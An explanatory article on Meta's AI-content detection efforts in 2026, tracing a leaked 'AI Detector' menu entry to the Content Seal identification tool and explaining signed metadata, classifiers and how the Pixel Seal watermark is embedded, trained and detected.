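# Meta's AI detector for Meta AI

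## The March 2026 report and the ways to identify AI-generated media

In March 2026, an unfinished menu entry called "AI Detector" appeared in Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. The name suggests a tool for checking whether a picture, a recording or a text came from generative AI, software that produces new media on request. On 15 March, TestingCatalog, a publication that tracks unreleased features in AI products, posted a screenshot of the entry on X and wrote that Meta was working on the feature. The entry led to a broken link. Dataconomy's *Meta AI tests new built-in “AI Detector” for synthetic content* (2026), published on 16 March, reported that Meta had not announced the feature or given a release date.

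TestingCatalog began in 2014 as a community of Android beta testers, and its founder, Alexey Shabanov, runs it from Berlin. Its *About us* page says that contributors search live products, public builds and interface changes for features that companies have not announced, and that they distinguish official announcements, observed tests and rumours. The post of 15 March was not labelled as any of these. TestingCatalog also seems to have published no fuller account of how the entry was found or how many users could see it, since it lists no article about Meta between 8 and 29 March.

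The menu entry, whose link was dead, shows only that someone had built it and put it into a version of Meta AI that an outsider could reach. The screenshot does not show what the entry would eventually open, when it would work, or whether Meta intended to release anything.

Meta has released some features that outsiders found early in its apps and removed others. In July 2023 the engineer and leaker Alessandro Paluzzi posted a screenshot of an unreleased Instagram label for AI-made content, which PetaPixel's *Meta Working on Labels for AI-Generated Content* (2023) covered. Meta's help pages now describe such labels as an ordinary part of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In June 2026 WIRED found dormant face-recognition software in the companion app for Meta's smart glasses, and Meta removed it a day after the story ran, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial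 recognition code* (2026). PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) reports that a Meta vice president declined to explain how it would have worked because "the feature does not exist". The app had contained several code libraries for face recognition, much more than a menu entry, but the discovery did not lead to a release.

Press coverage of the AI Detector added no new evidence. Dataconomy and TechBriefly both relied on the single post, said so, and treated the tool's abilities as unknown. ValueYourNetwork, an influencer-marketing agency, went beyond what a screenshot of an inactive menu can support. Its article credited the find to "several tech watchdogs", took the entry as a sign that development was advanced, and supposed that the tool would start with text and images.

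In March, nobody outside Meta knew whether the feature would check text, images, audio or video, or whether it would recognise any company's output or only Meta's own. On 7 July 2026, Meta previewed a public identification tool, a web page that checks whether an image carries the invisible watermark of Meta's own image generator. The March entry was probably an early trace of this tool, since its name fits the same purpose and it appeared less than four months earlier. However, Meta is not known to have confirmed the link, and NoypiGeeks reported in July that the tool was not yet part of the chatbot, where the entry had appeared.

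### Metadata, watermarks and classifiers

Whether a detector can cover every company's output depends largely on how it works. It can read signed metadata attached to a file, find a watermark that the generator hid in the content, or use a classifier to look for statistical traces that generators leave unintentionally. Signed metadata and watermarks give information about provenance, meaning where a file came from and how it was made. A classifier estimates only whether AI made the file. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on its watermark, treats these as different tasks because even a reliable detector of AI content would not necessarily establish where that content came from.

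Signed metadata is a record that travels with a file and is sealed so that tampering can be detected. Under C2PA Content Credentials, an open standard for such records, the generator or camera records what made the file and when, and editing software can add what it changed and where. The software then signs the record with a cryptographic key. If someone later tampers with the record, the signature no longer matches, and a checking program can report the mismatch. Ordinary metadata, such as the date and camera model that a phone stores with a photograph, lacks this protection, and anyone can rewrite it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, cautions that a valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the record is intact, but the signer may have recorded something false.

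Signed metadata provides the most detail and requires the most cooperation. The generator's maker has to sign the file, and every program and website that handles it afterwards has to keep the record, but often one of them does not. Screenshots don't preserve the metadata, and some social networks delete it during upload. A checker can infer very little from missing metadata, because many genuine photographs never had any. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) argues that to deter people from stripping metadata, checkers would have to treat files without it as suspect, which would require genuine media to carry it too.

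An invisible watermark avoids this weakness because it is part of the content itself. An encoder embeds a pattern by changing the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder later recovers the pattern. Susser and colleagues write that an AI watermark should remain detectable after considerable alteration, unlike a digital signature, which should break when someone alters a document.

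The company that runs the generator must insert the watermark, and anyone who wants to check a file needs access to a suitable decoder. Companies may publish the decoder, license it to chosen partners or keep it private. Sites that repost the file do not need to cooperate, as long as their processing leaves the watermark readable. The decoder usually returns a little provenance information or an identifier that points to a fuller record elsewhere. Young and colleagues see such an identifier as useful for finding signed metadata that the file has lost.

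Reading a watermark is a statistical test. The detector calculates how likely the pattern would be in an unmarked file and reports a watermark only when that probability is low enough. Because the designers chose the pattern, they can often set a firm limit on false positives, which are unmarked files reported as marked. False negatives are harder to control because heavy editing can erase the watermark, a determined person can remove it, and a picture from another company's generator may never have had it.

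A classifier can in principle examine output from any company's generator, because it needs no help from that company. Developers train a model on many AI-generated and real pictures, and it learns differences in texture, noise or other fine structure. The model gives each new picture a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a picture counts as AI-generated. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, describes one such product, which Nvidia introduced for newsrooms in summer 2026. It looks for statistical traces in video and doesn't need a watermark. The broadcasters' own trial of the demonstration version gave mixed results.

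Developers train generators to produce output that resembles human-made media as closely as possible. Susser and colleagues argue that a classifier therefore has to exploit whatever imperfections remain. It can miss AI pictures and mistake real ones for AI. Young and colleagues hold that classifiers will never be fully reliable, and that as they improve and people trust them more, their remaining errors do more damage. The researchers would still use classifiers as a last resort for media without marks, and as the main defence against people who run open-source generators for hostile purposes.

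Young and colleagues also discuss fingerprinting, in which a service compares a file with a database of known files. Fingerprinting can find copies of a registered picture, but it cannot classify a new one.

### One picture, screenshotted and reposted

If a generator attaches signed metadata to a picture and embeds a watermark in it, a checker can use all three methods on the intact original file. A screenshot of the picture is a new file made from what is on the screen, so it lacks the signed metadata. It can still contain the watermark, which is part of the pixels. NoypiGeeks reported that Meta's identification tool recognised screenshots of marked pictures.

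Sharing a picture such as a screenshot on a social network typically recompresses and resizes it and may crop it, according to *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026). These changes can weaken or remove the fine traces that many classifiers use. Whether the watermark remains detectable depends on the edit. Cropping in particular caused problems for Meta's tool in the Reuters tests described in Yildirim's *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* (2026).

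A study from the Alan Turing Institute in London offers a real-world comparison for the reposting step. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) collected pictures that people had posted on X in late April 2026 as the work of GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI image generator, and compared them with photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. He tested signed metadata, the SynthID watermark that OpenAI had adopted from Google, and four classifiers on 400 of these images.

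| Method | AI pictures recognised, of 200 | Photographs wrongly flagged, of 200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| C2PA metadata | 0 | 0 |
| SynthID watermark | 36 | 0 |
| Community Forensics, open classifier | 19 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned SigLIP2, open classifier | 169 | 38 |
| SigLIP2 and DINOv2 combined, open classifier | 159 | 22 |
| Hive Moderation, commercial classifier | 168 | 0 |

The metadata was missing because X removes it on upload. The watermark result looks poor mainly because of timing. None of the 145 pictures posted before 25 April contained SynthID, while 36 of the 55 posted from that day on did, and Ali infers that OpenAI had only just begun to mark its output. The 36 out of 55 is not a survival rate for the watermark, because some people may have posted pictures they had made days earlier, and without the metadata Ali could not verify that every picture came from GPT-Image-2. There were no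 false positives among the 200 photographs, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%.

Results varied widely among the classifiers. The three open models predate GPT-Image-2, so they could not have been trained on its images. Hive's model could apparently recognize them, and listed GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source of 117 of the 168 pictures it flagged. Community Forensics gave AI pictures higher scores than photographs, but it missed nine in ten AI pictures because their scores fell below its preset threshold.

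False positives also matter more in ordinary use than in a test with equal numbers of real and AI pictures. On Ali's full set of 4,000 images, the fine-tuned SigLIP2 model caught 85.0% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 16.8% of the photographs. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 pictures were AI-generated, the model would flag 85 of them and about 151 real ones, so most of the pictures it flagged would be real. Requiring detectors to agree helps. When Ali counted a picture as AI-generated only if at least two of the five detectors (the four classifiers and SynthID) flagged it, he caught 183 of 200 AI pictures and wrongly flagged 4 real ones.

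AI-generated images are harder still to identify after repeated sharing. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images through messaging and social platforms two to six times each, then tested 17 classifiers on them. Fourteen recognised fewer AI images than before. The detection rate of one, SAFE, fell by 97 percentage points, while a few barely changed. The researchers also printed images and scanned or photographed the prints, and photographed images on screens. Even some classifiers that had performed well on shared images failed on these copies. DIRE's detection rate for AI images, for example, fell from about 90% to 1.4%. The best classifier overall reached 89.59% accuracy, but only after the researchers fine-tuned it on part of the same dataset.

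Newer classifiers have narrowed the gap somewhat. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports that a simple classifier built on MetaCLIP2, a general-purpose vision model from Meta, is about 72% accurate on both shared and recaptured images from that dataset. Photographing a screen can also defeat a watermark. EBU Spotlight found that SynthID's detector missed a photograph of a Google-made image on a display. A screenshot alters the image much less, because it involves no camera lens or screen glare.

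The watermark is the best remaining source of provenance for the reposted screenshot, if the repost has not damaged it too badly and the checker has the right decoder. A classifier can provide additional evidence. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of detection services, calls classifiers the only recourse for material from generators that add no marks.

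## The identification tool Meta released in July 2026

On 7 July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, the first image generator from its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Muse Image adds an invisible watermark called Content Seal to its pictures, and the same day Meta gave the public access to a preview of a web page that checks pictures for it.

Muse Image creates pictures from written requests and edits photographs that users supply. According to Meta's technical announcement, *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), it launched in the Meta AI app and website, Instagram Stories in the United States, and WhatsApp in some countries. In *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), a companion post for general readers, Meta invites people to download the results and share them anywhere. Meta cannot put a label next to a picture once it leaves Meta's apps, so people who see it elsewhere need another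 way to find out where it came from. According to Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*, some earlier versions of Meta AI stamped a small logo in the bottom right corner, but the new models add no visible mark.

The checker was a small part of the launch. The technical announcement, which Meta lists as a 15-minute read, covers Content Seal and the checker in one paragraph near the end. The post for general readers, as updated on 10 July, mentions neither. The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* called Content Seal "basically a footnote" to the announcement. In a post on X the same day, Meta (2026) gave the page's address and described it as a "public identification tool".

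### What a positive or negative result means

A user uploads an image, and the tool checks it for Content Seal. According to Meta's FAQ, quoted by Engadget, a positive result means that someone generated or edited the image with the Meta AI app or website. A negative result means it is "unlikely that the image was processed" with either of them.

The tool therefore checks whether Meta AI made or edited a picture, not whether AI in general generated it. The table shows how Meta's definitions apply to four pictures, assuming any watermark is still readable.

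| Picture | Did Meta AI make or edit it? | Did AI generate it? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene generated with Muse Image in the Meta AI app | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Holiday photograph from which Muse Image erased a stranger | Yes | Only a small part | Positive |
| Picture from another company's generator | No | Yes | Negative |
| Unedited photograph from a camera | No | No | Negative |

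The holiday photograph is a realistic case, since Meta advertises Muse Image for removing people from the background of a shot and for restoring old family pictures. Meta's definition of a positive result covers both an edited photograph like this and an invented scene, so someone who takes "positive" to mean "fake" could dismiss a largely genuine photograph. Taking "negative" to mean "real" could also lead someone to accept a picture generated entirely by another company's tool.

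Meta's own wording can cause this confusion. The technical announcement introduces Content Seal as a way to help people "verify whether an image is AI-generated". Three sentences later, Meta correctly describes the tool more narrowly, as an initial way to understand whether an image came from Meta AI.

It is also unclear whether all Muse Image pictures carry the watermark. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* reports that Content Seal is in every image the model produces. But in the technical announcement, Meta promises it only for images created in the Meta AI app and on the Meta AI website, although people could also use Muse Image through Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta may watermark those pictures too. If it does not, a negative result for a picture made in Instagram Stories would fit Meta's definition but mislead anyone checking whether Meta's model made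 it.

### Engadget's test

Engadget's reporter made pictures with Meta AI and uploaded them to the tool the same day. The tool found the watermark in images Meta AI had generated entirely, images it had only edited, and screenshots of the reporter's images. Engadget gives no counts, and "a handful" of uploads was enough to reach the daily limit, so the test shows that the tool can work but not how often it fails. In a larger Reuters test, published on 10 July, the tool recognised all 40 original images but missed 55% of them after cropping, The Next Web reports. Neither article gives a false-positive rate.

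The tool could not identify pictures from the reporter's older chats because earlier Meta models had made them, and at launch, as Engadget notes, it covered only images created or edited with Muse Image. Those pictures did come from Meta AI, so they are a significant exception to Meta's definition of a negative result, and a user who had read only the definition would not know about it. For a picture that could date from before July 2026, a negative result is weak evidence of whether Meta AI made it.

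Engadget does not explain the daily limit on checks, and Meta is not known to have published the number allowed. The limit matters little to someone checking a single picture, but a fact-checker with many images from a breaking story could reach it quickly. It may also improve security by slowing down anyone who tries to remove the watermark by repeatedly editing a picture and checking it until the result is negative. Meta is not known to have given this as its reason for the limit.

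The reporter also asked the chatbot in the Meta AI app about an image that the web tool had just identified. The chatbot correctly replied that it had no means of checking. It also said that Meta AI "doesn't automatically watermark images", which was false, since the web tool had found a watermark in that image. The language model behind the chatbot probably had no connection to the decoder and no up-to-date information about Content Seal. The chatbot is an obvious place to ask about a Meta AI picture, so a confident wrong answer could stop users from looking for the web page.

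### Changes since July

By early September the tool accepted video and audio files as well as images, and users could paste an item's public web address instead of uploading the file, according to EBU Spotlight. In that case the tool presumably examines the copy at that address, which may have lost some quality when the site recompressed it.

The tool accepts videos of up to 50 MB, a limit that EBU Spotlight warns could make it difficult to check higher-quality footage. Google's and TikTok's detectors accept up to 100 MB. At 10 megabits per second, a plausible rate for high-definition video, 50 MB holds 40 seconds. A user would have to cut a longer clip or compress it further, and compression may weaken the watermark the tool detects.

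The tool accepts video, but that does not show which videos carry Content Seal. In July, Meta planned to extend the watermark to video "soon", and gave the same timetable for releasing Muse Video, which generates video with sound. EBU Spotlight says the tool detects material made with Meta's tools, but names only Muse Image. By early November, Meta was bringing AI-made dances to Instagram Stories, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*. Meta is not known to have confirmed that those dances carry Content Seal or that Muse Video produces them.

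Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that every AI provider offering its products in the European Union had to make its content detectable "in some way" by 2 December 2026. That is a legal reason to expect some kind of mark, but Meta could meet the requirement without using Content Seal. Until Meta says which of its video and audio generators embed the watermark, a negative result for a video or audio recording is weaker evidence than one for a recent picture.

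The tool was still available in mid-October, when Tom's Guide published *Is that image real?*, a four-step guide to using it. The guide's full title refers to verifying "Meta AI images", but the line beneath it describes a tool that checks whether files "have been created or edited with AI". Three months after the launch, it was still easy to confuse checking whether a file came from Meta AI with checking whether it came from any AI.

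Meta is not known to have added the check to its chatbot by early December. Google had already added a check for its own watermark to its chatbot, Gemini. According to EBU Spotlight, anyone can give Gemini an image or video and ask whether it was made with AI. A similar function in Meta AI would remove the contradiction that Engadget found, if the chatbot passed the file to the decoder instead of answering from its general knowledge.

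### Whether the March menu entry became this tool

If the identification tool and the AI Detector are the same project, most of the questions left open in March are now settled. The tool first covered images and later video and audio, and it recognises only Meta's own output. ValueYourNetwork guessed that the feature would start with text and images. It was right about images, but no text checking is known to have appeared.

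Those answers apply to the AI Detector only if it is connected to the July tool. Their purpose and timing suggest that it is. Both belong to Meta AI and concern the detection of AI-made content, and the tool came out 114 days after TestingCatalog posted its screenshot. The broken link in the March menu entry is also consistent with a connection, because the July tool is a separate web page and a link to it would have behaved the same way before Meta published the page.

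Indicator reports that a California law in force from 2 August 2026 requires AI providers with at least one million users to offer a public detector for their own content. Meta was probably working on one by the spring, so a trace of it in a March version of Meta AI would not be surprising. The law may also explain why Meta released the tool in July, less than four weeks before the requirement took effect.

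The Verge presents Content Seal as Meta's response to its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions and in March called on it to use its own tools against deceptive AI content. The Board's criticism may have added pressure. But if the menu entry belonged to this project, Meta had already begun work on a detector by mid-March, so the Board's call is less likely to have prompted the project.

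The names are less helpful. PCWPlus' *Gyerekjáték átverni a Meta MI-felismerőjét*, a Hungarian article of 14 July, calls the tool "Meta AI Detector", which seems to match the March entry. But this may be a journalist's description, since any detector from Meta could be called that. In its launch posts, Meta called it a "detection tool" and an "identification tool", and labelled the link to it "Check Content Seal". A company can easily rename a feature before release, so the different wording is only slight evidence against a connection.

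The entry's location is a stronger reason for doubt. TestingCatalog found it inside Meta AI, while the July tool was a web page that the chatbot could not use. The entry might have been a shortcut to that page, which Meta later dropped. It might also have belonged to an unreleased version of the check, built into the chatbot and using the same decoder. Or it might have been a separate experiment, perhaps with a classifier for any company's output, as the broad name "AI Detector" would suggest. EBU Spotlight notes that Meta already had internal detection systems, so it would not have needed Content Seal for such an experiment.

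A separate experiment seems the least likely of these, because Meta would have had to prepare two public detectors for the same product within four months, one of which then disappeared without comment. Choosing between a dropped shortcut and an unreleased chatbot function is harder. The entry and the tool probably came from the same effort to offer a public check, but the entry would not necessarily have opened the page Meta released in July. A statement from Meta could settle the matter, as could finding that the broken link used the July page's address.

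## How an invisible watermark is embedded and read

The identification tool uses a decoder that looks for the Content Seal watermark in a file. As of early December 2026, Meta does not seem to have published the design of the decoder or the watermark. Its launch announcement calls Content Seal "a hidden provenance signal" and gives no technical details. Meta told Engadget that the version in Muse Image is proprietary and that the company had earlier released open-source versions of the technology.

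The published watermark most similar to Content Seal is probably Pixel Seal, an image watermark that Meta's research laboratory released in December 2025. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes its design, training and tests in detail, which makes the paper the best available guide to how a watermark like Content Seal works. But nothing shows that the two watermarks are the same. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a paper on policy and technical capabilities, states that it is unclear how closely the schemes Meta and Google have published match the ones they use in their products. Meta could have changed the length of the message, the strength of the watermark or the edits used in training, and any of these changes would affect the results.

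Pixel Seal belongs to Meta Seal, which Meta describes as a family of open-source watermarking tools for images, video, audio and text. Some of the models, including Pixel Seal, Video Seal and Watermark Anything, mark a finished file, whatever program made it. Watermark Anything can also hide separate messages in different parts of an image. A companion model, Sync Seal, helps reverse geometric changes such as rotation. Other models embed the watermark as a generator produces the content. The family also includes methods for marking training data, so the data's owner can later check whether someone trained a model on it.

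*The Stable Signature* (2023) introduced one of the models that work during generation. Its developers fine-tuned part of an image generator so that every picture it made carried a signature. Video Seal followed in 2024. It saves time by marking only key frames and spreading the signal to the others, according to Maginative's *Meta Releases Video Seal, an Open Source Watermarking Tool for AI Video*. Meta has not disclosed whether Muse Image adds Content Seal during generation or afterwards.

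### Embedding and reading the message

Pixel Seal uses one neural network, the embedder, to hide a 256-bit message in a picture and another, the extractor, to read it back. The embedder has 43.8 million parameters and the extractor 33.4 million, so both are small compared with current image generators.

The embedder receives the picture and the message and produces a pattern. The software scales this pattern and adds it to the picture:

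x_w = x + α · (w ⊙ JND(x))

- x is the original picture, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
- w is the watermark pattern, with a number between −1 and 1 for each of those values. The embedder computes it from both the picture and the message, so the same message produces different patterns in different pictures.
- JND(x) is a map with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. JND stands for "just-noticeable difference". A fixed function assigns high numbers where people are unlikely to notice a change, such as along edges, and low numbers elsewhere, such as in a clear sky.
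- ⊙ means multiplying the pattern by the map, pixel by pixel.
- α is the overall strength of the watermark, 0.2 in the released model.
- x_w is the watermarked picture.

For example, suppose that w is 0.2 at two pixels, one in the sky, where the map has the value 0.1, and one on the edge of a roof, where the map has the value 0.5. The sky pixel changes by 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004 and the roof pixel by 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, these are changes of about one level and five levels.

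People may then crop, compress or screenshot the picture. The extractor needs only the resulting file, not the original. It returns 256 numbers between 0 and 1, which the software rounds to zeros and ones. Bit accuracy is the share of these bits that match the embedded message, and guessing would give about 50%.

Raising α makes the bits easier to read but changes the picture more. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured this on 85 images. They compared each marked image with its original using PSNR, which measures pixel differences in decibels, with higher values meaning smaller differences. They then compressed the marked images as JPEGs at quality 75 and read the messages.

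| Strength α | PSNR before compression | Average bit accuracy after compression | Images with all 256 bits correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 51.6 dB | 90.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.125 | 49.8 dB | 96.5% | 10.6% |
| 0.15 | 48.3 dB | 98.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 45.9 dB | 99.8% | 76.5% |
| 0.4 | 40.1 dB | 99.9% | 87.1% |

Raising the strength to 0.15 achieves most of the gain in bit accuracy. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 adds only 0.1 percentage points but roughly doubles the typical change to a pixel, from about 1.3 brightness levels to 2.5. The last column matters only for recovering an unknown message exactly, because a detector checking for a known message can tolerate many wrong bits.

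### Training for robustness and invisibility

Nobody programs where in the picture each bit should go. The embedder and extractor learn a shared method through training, which for Pixel Seal took 600,000 steps with 256 pictures in each. At every step, the training program does the following:

1. It embeds messages in the pictures.
2. It edits the marked pictures at random, for example by cropping, resizing or rotating them, changing their brightness or contrast, or compressing them.
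3. It passes the edited pictures to the extractor and compares the output with the embedded messages.
4. It adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the errors.

The program measures error with cross-entropy. If m is the correct bit and m̃ is the extractor's output for it, the penalty is −[m log m̃ + (1 − m) log(1 − m̃)], averaged over all 256 bits. When the correct bit is 1, an output of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11, an output of 0.5, which favors neither value, adds 0.69, and an output of 0.1, which strongly favors 0, adds 2.30. Because the program measures these penalties after the edits, it favors patterns that remain readable in damaged pictures.

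To adjust the embedder, the program has to calculate how small changes in the marked picture would affect the errors after editing. This calculation does not work for JPEG compression, which involves rounding. Souček and colleagues therefore give the extractor the compressed picture but calculate the adjustments as if compression had left the picture unchanged.

The message penalty alone would produce a robust but conspicuous watermark, so developers add a penalty for visible changes, which alone would produce no watermark. They often use a pixel-wise penalty such as mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the pixel values of the marked picture and the original. But mean squared error treats a change in a smooth sky the same as an equally large change in foliage, even though people notice the change in the sky more easily.

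Pixel Seal replaces such penalties with a discriminator, a third network used only during training. The discriminator learns to tell original pictures from marked ones, and the embedder learns to produce marked pictures that the discriminator classifies as originals. As the discriminator gets better at finding artefacts, the embedder has to remove them or move them to places where they are harder to detect.

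The developers can adjust this pressure by multiplying the difference between the marked and original pictures by a factor β before the discriminator receives them. A β above 1 makes artefacts easier to detect, so the embedder has to make the real watermark fainter, while a β below 1 allows a stronger one.

Souček and colleagues trained versions of Pixel Seal with individual parts removed or changed, and tested them on 100 photographs. In the table, geometric edits include cropping and rotation, and combined edits are a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression applied together. The visibility score comes from a model trained on Meta's own user study. A score of 1 means 75% of observers would notice a difference from the original.

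| Version | Bit accuracy after geometric edits | Bit accuracy after combined edits | Visibility score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Released design (β = 1) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| No discriminator | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| No JND map | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.34 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Small mean-squared-error penalty | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Training at a fixed 256 × 256 pixels | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

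The discriminator and the JND map both make the watermark much less visible and only slightly less robust. The case for dropping pixel-wise penalties is weaker. Adding a small penalty changed the results only slightly, and even made the watermark a little less visible. But when the researchers gave that penalty ten times as much weight, bit accuracy stayed at 50% and the model learned no watermark. This suggests that leaving the penalty out helps mainly because developers have one fewer setting to get right.

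Timing matters too. An embedder that has not yet learned to hide a message can satisfy the discriminator by adding nothing, and training then gets stuck. Souček and colleagues avoid this by training in three stages:

1. They set α to 1.0 and use only the message penalty. The watermark is plainly visible, but the embedder and extractor learn to communicate. This stage lasts until bit accuracy stops improving.
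2. They introduce the discriminator and gradually lower α from 1.0 to 0.2. The reduction follows part of a cosine curve, so it starts slowly: halfway through, α is still about 0.77.
3. They continue training at the final strength of 0.2. Developers can use this stage to adapt the model to particular kinds of pictures or edits.

When the researchers started with α at 0.2, or used the discriminator from the beginning, bit accuracy stayed at 50%. They stopped both runs after 100 epochs without improvement.

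Pixel Seal's embedder works on a copy of the picture reduced to 256 × 256 pixels (last row of the table), because computing a watermark directly for millions of pixels would take too much processing power. The software enlarges the resulting pattern to the size of the original picture, multiplies it by the JND map and adds it to the original. For a picture of 1280 × 1280 pixels, each point in the small pattern covers 25 pixels. To read the message, the software reduces the marked picture to the same 256 × 256 size.

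Enlarging the pattern can spread it from an edge into the flat area beside it and expose artefacts that were invisible at the smaller size. It can also make the message harder to read, because the software enlarges the pattern, adds it to a picture and shrinks it again, which alters what the embedder produced. An extractor trained only on small pictures has not been trained to handle this alteration.

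Souček and colleagues therefore include the whole process in training. They compute the JND map, apply the edits and run the discriminator at the larger size, then shrink the picture for the extractor. For practical reasons, they limit training pictures to 768 pixels on a side. Compared with training at a fixed 256 × 256, this raises bit accuracy from 0.81 to 0.93 after geometric edits and from 0.68 to 0.94 after combined edits. They attribute part of the gain to also varying the proportions of the training pictures.

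The difference after combined edits is large enough to affect detection. A bit accuracy of 0.94 corresponds to about 241 correct bits out of 256, and 0.68 to about 174. A false-positive rate below one in a million requires 167 correct bits, only slightly below the lower figure, so many individual pictures would probably have fewer than 167.

### How many bits have to match

If the operator puts the same message in every picture, the detector can compare the bits it reads with that message and count the matches. The extractor always outputs 256 bits, even for an unmarked picture, so the detector needs a threshold that chance matches will rarely reach.

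If we assume for now that each bit read from an unmarked picture is like an independent flip of a fair coin, a four-bit message has 16 equally likely readings. One matches the message completely and four match it in exactly three places, so a detector that required at least three matching bits would wrongly flag 5 in 16 unmarked pictures, or about 31%.

The same counting works for a message of any length. Of the 2ⁿ possible readings of n bits, C(n, i) match the message in exactly i places, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of n. If the detector requires at least t matches, its false-positive rate is

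P = [C(n, t) + C(n, t + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Suppose the operator wants a false positive rate of at most one in a million. Of the 4,294,967,296 possible readings of a 32-bit message, 496 match it in exactly 30 places, 32 match in 31, and one matches in all 32. These 529 readings give a rate of 0.12 in a million. Accepting 29 matches would add 4,960 readings and raise the rate to 1.28 in a million, so the detector must require at least 30.

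For a 256-bit message, requiring 166 matches gives 1.18 false positives in a million, and requiring 167 gives 0.62. The threshold is therefore 167, or 65% of the bits, compared with 94% for the 32-bit message. The next table gives the thresholds that Kazempourradi and colleagues calculated for several message lengths, with the expected number of false positives per billion unmarked pictures.

| Message length | Matches required | Share of bits | Wrong bits allowed | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures |
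|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 30 | 94% | 2 | about 120 |
| 64 | 51 | 80% | 13 | about 940 |
| 100 | 74 | 74% | 26 | about 830 |
| 256 | 167 | 65% | 89 | about 620 |
| 1,024 | 589 | 58% | 435 | about 830 |

A rate of exactly one in a million would give 1,000 false alarms per billion unmarked files. The actual numbers are lower because the threshold has to be a whole number of bits. A 16-bit message is too short to reach the target. An unmarked file has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching every bit, which would give about 15,000 false alarms per billion.

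A longer message tolerates more damage because the share of bits that match by chance stays closer to 50%. For an n-bit message, an unmarked picture produces n/2 matches on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For 256 bits, the standard deviation is 8, or about 3% of the message. For 32 bits, it is 2.8, or about 9%. Both thresholds are nearly five standard deviations above the average, but that distance is a much smaller share of the longer message.

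Suppose an edit leaves each bit with an 80% chance of being correct, independently of the others. A 32-bit message would then reach its threshold only about 3% of the time. A 256-bit message would have about 205 correct bits on average and would fall below its threshold of 167 less than once in ten million attempts. Real edits do not damage bits so evenly, but the advantage of a longer message also appears in measurements. In the JPEG test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, bit accuracy was 99.4% for the 32-bit Watermark Anything model and 98.8% for Pixel Seal at a strength of 0.15, but 2.4% of the Watermark Anything images failed to reach their threshold, while every Pixel Seal image reached its own.

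Adding more bits does not always help, because they have to fit into the same picture without becoming visible. ChunkySeal, a larger relative of Video Seal, carries 1,024 bits, and only 58% of them have to match for the watermark to be detected. In the same test, its average bit accuracy was 93.4%, and about 6% of images fell below the threshold.

An operator can also choose a stricter threshold than one in a million. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), which uses Pixel Seal on 500 images, sets the threshold at 75% of the bits, halfway between guessing and a perfect reading. By the formula, an unmarked picture would match at least 192 of 256 bits about once in four quadrillion attempts. But the detector can then tolerate only 64 wrong bits instead of 89, so it will miss more watermarked pictures that have been damaged.

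A stricter threshold is useful when a detector checks for more than one message. If a company gave different messages to different users or products, an unmarked picture would have more chances to match one by accident. With 1,000 messages and a threshold of 167, false alarms could rise from about 620 to as many as 620,000 per billion pictures. With a threshold of 192, there would be almost none. Meta has not disclosed how long Content Seal's message is, whether all pictures carry the same one, or what threshold the identification tool uses.

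How a detector decides that an image is watermarked can matter as much as the watermark itself. TrustMark, another image watermark, has its own detector that works without an expected message. It reports a watermark whenever the bits it reads are close enough to any of many valid codewords. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested it on 85 unmarked images, each in its original form and after three ordinary edits. Depending on the TrustMark variant, it wrongly reported a watermark in at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of the images. When they instead compared the same readings with one expected message and required 74 of 100 bits to match, there were no false positives.

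### Do unmarked pictures behave like coin flips?

The formula gives the right false-positive rate only if the bits that the extractor reads from unmarked pictures are fair (zeros and ones are equally likely) and independent (one bit gives no information about another). Training doesn't guarantee either condition. The extractor might return more zeros than ones, or return similar bits for all pictures with large areas of sky.

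Souček and colleagues present the formula as a major advantage of hiding a message, because developers do not have to calibrate the detector carefully on unmarked pictures. Tests of other image watermarks mostly support this claim. *The Stable Signature* reports a test that read messages from 1.4 million unmarked pictures and compared each one with ten random 48-bit messages. The measured and calculated false-positive rates were almost identical down to about one in a million, and below that the measured rate was slightly lower. *LaWa* (2024) tested another 48-bit watermark with 100 random messages and also found fewer false positives than the formula predicted when the detector required more than 33 matching bits.

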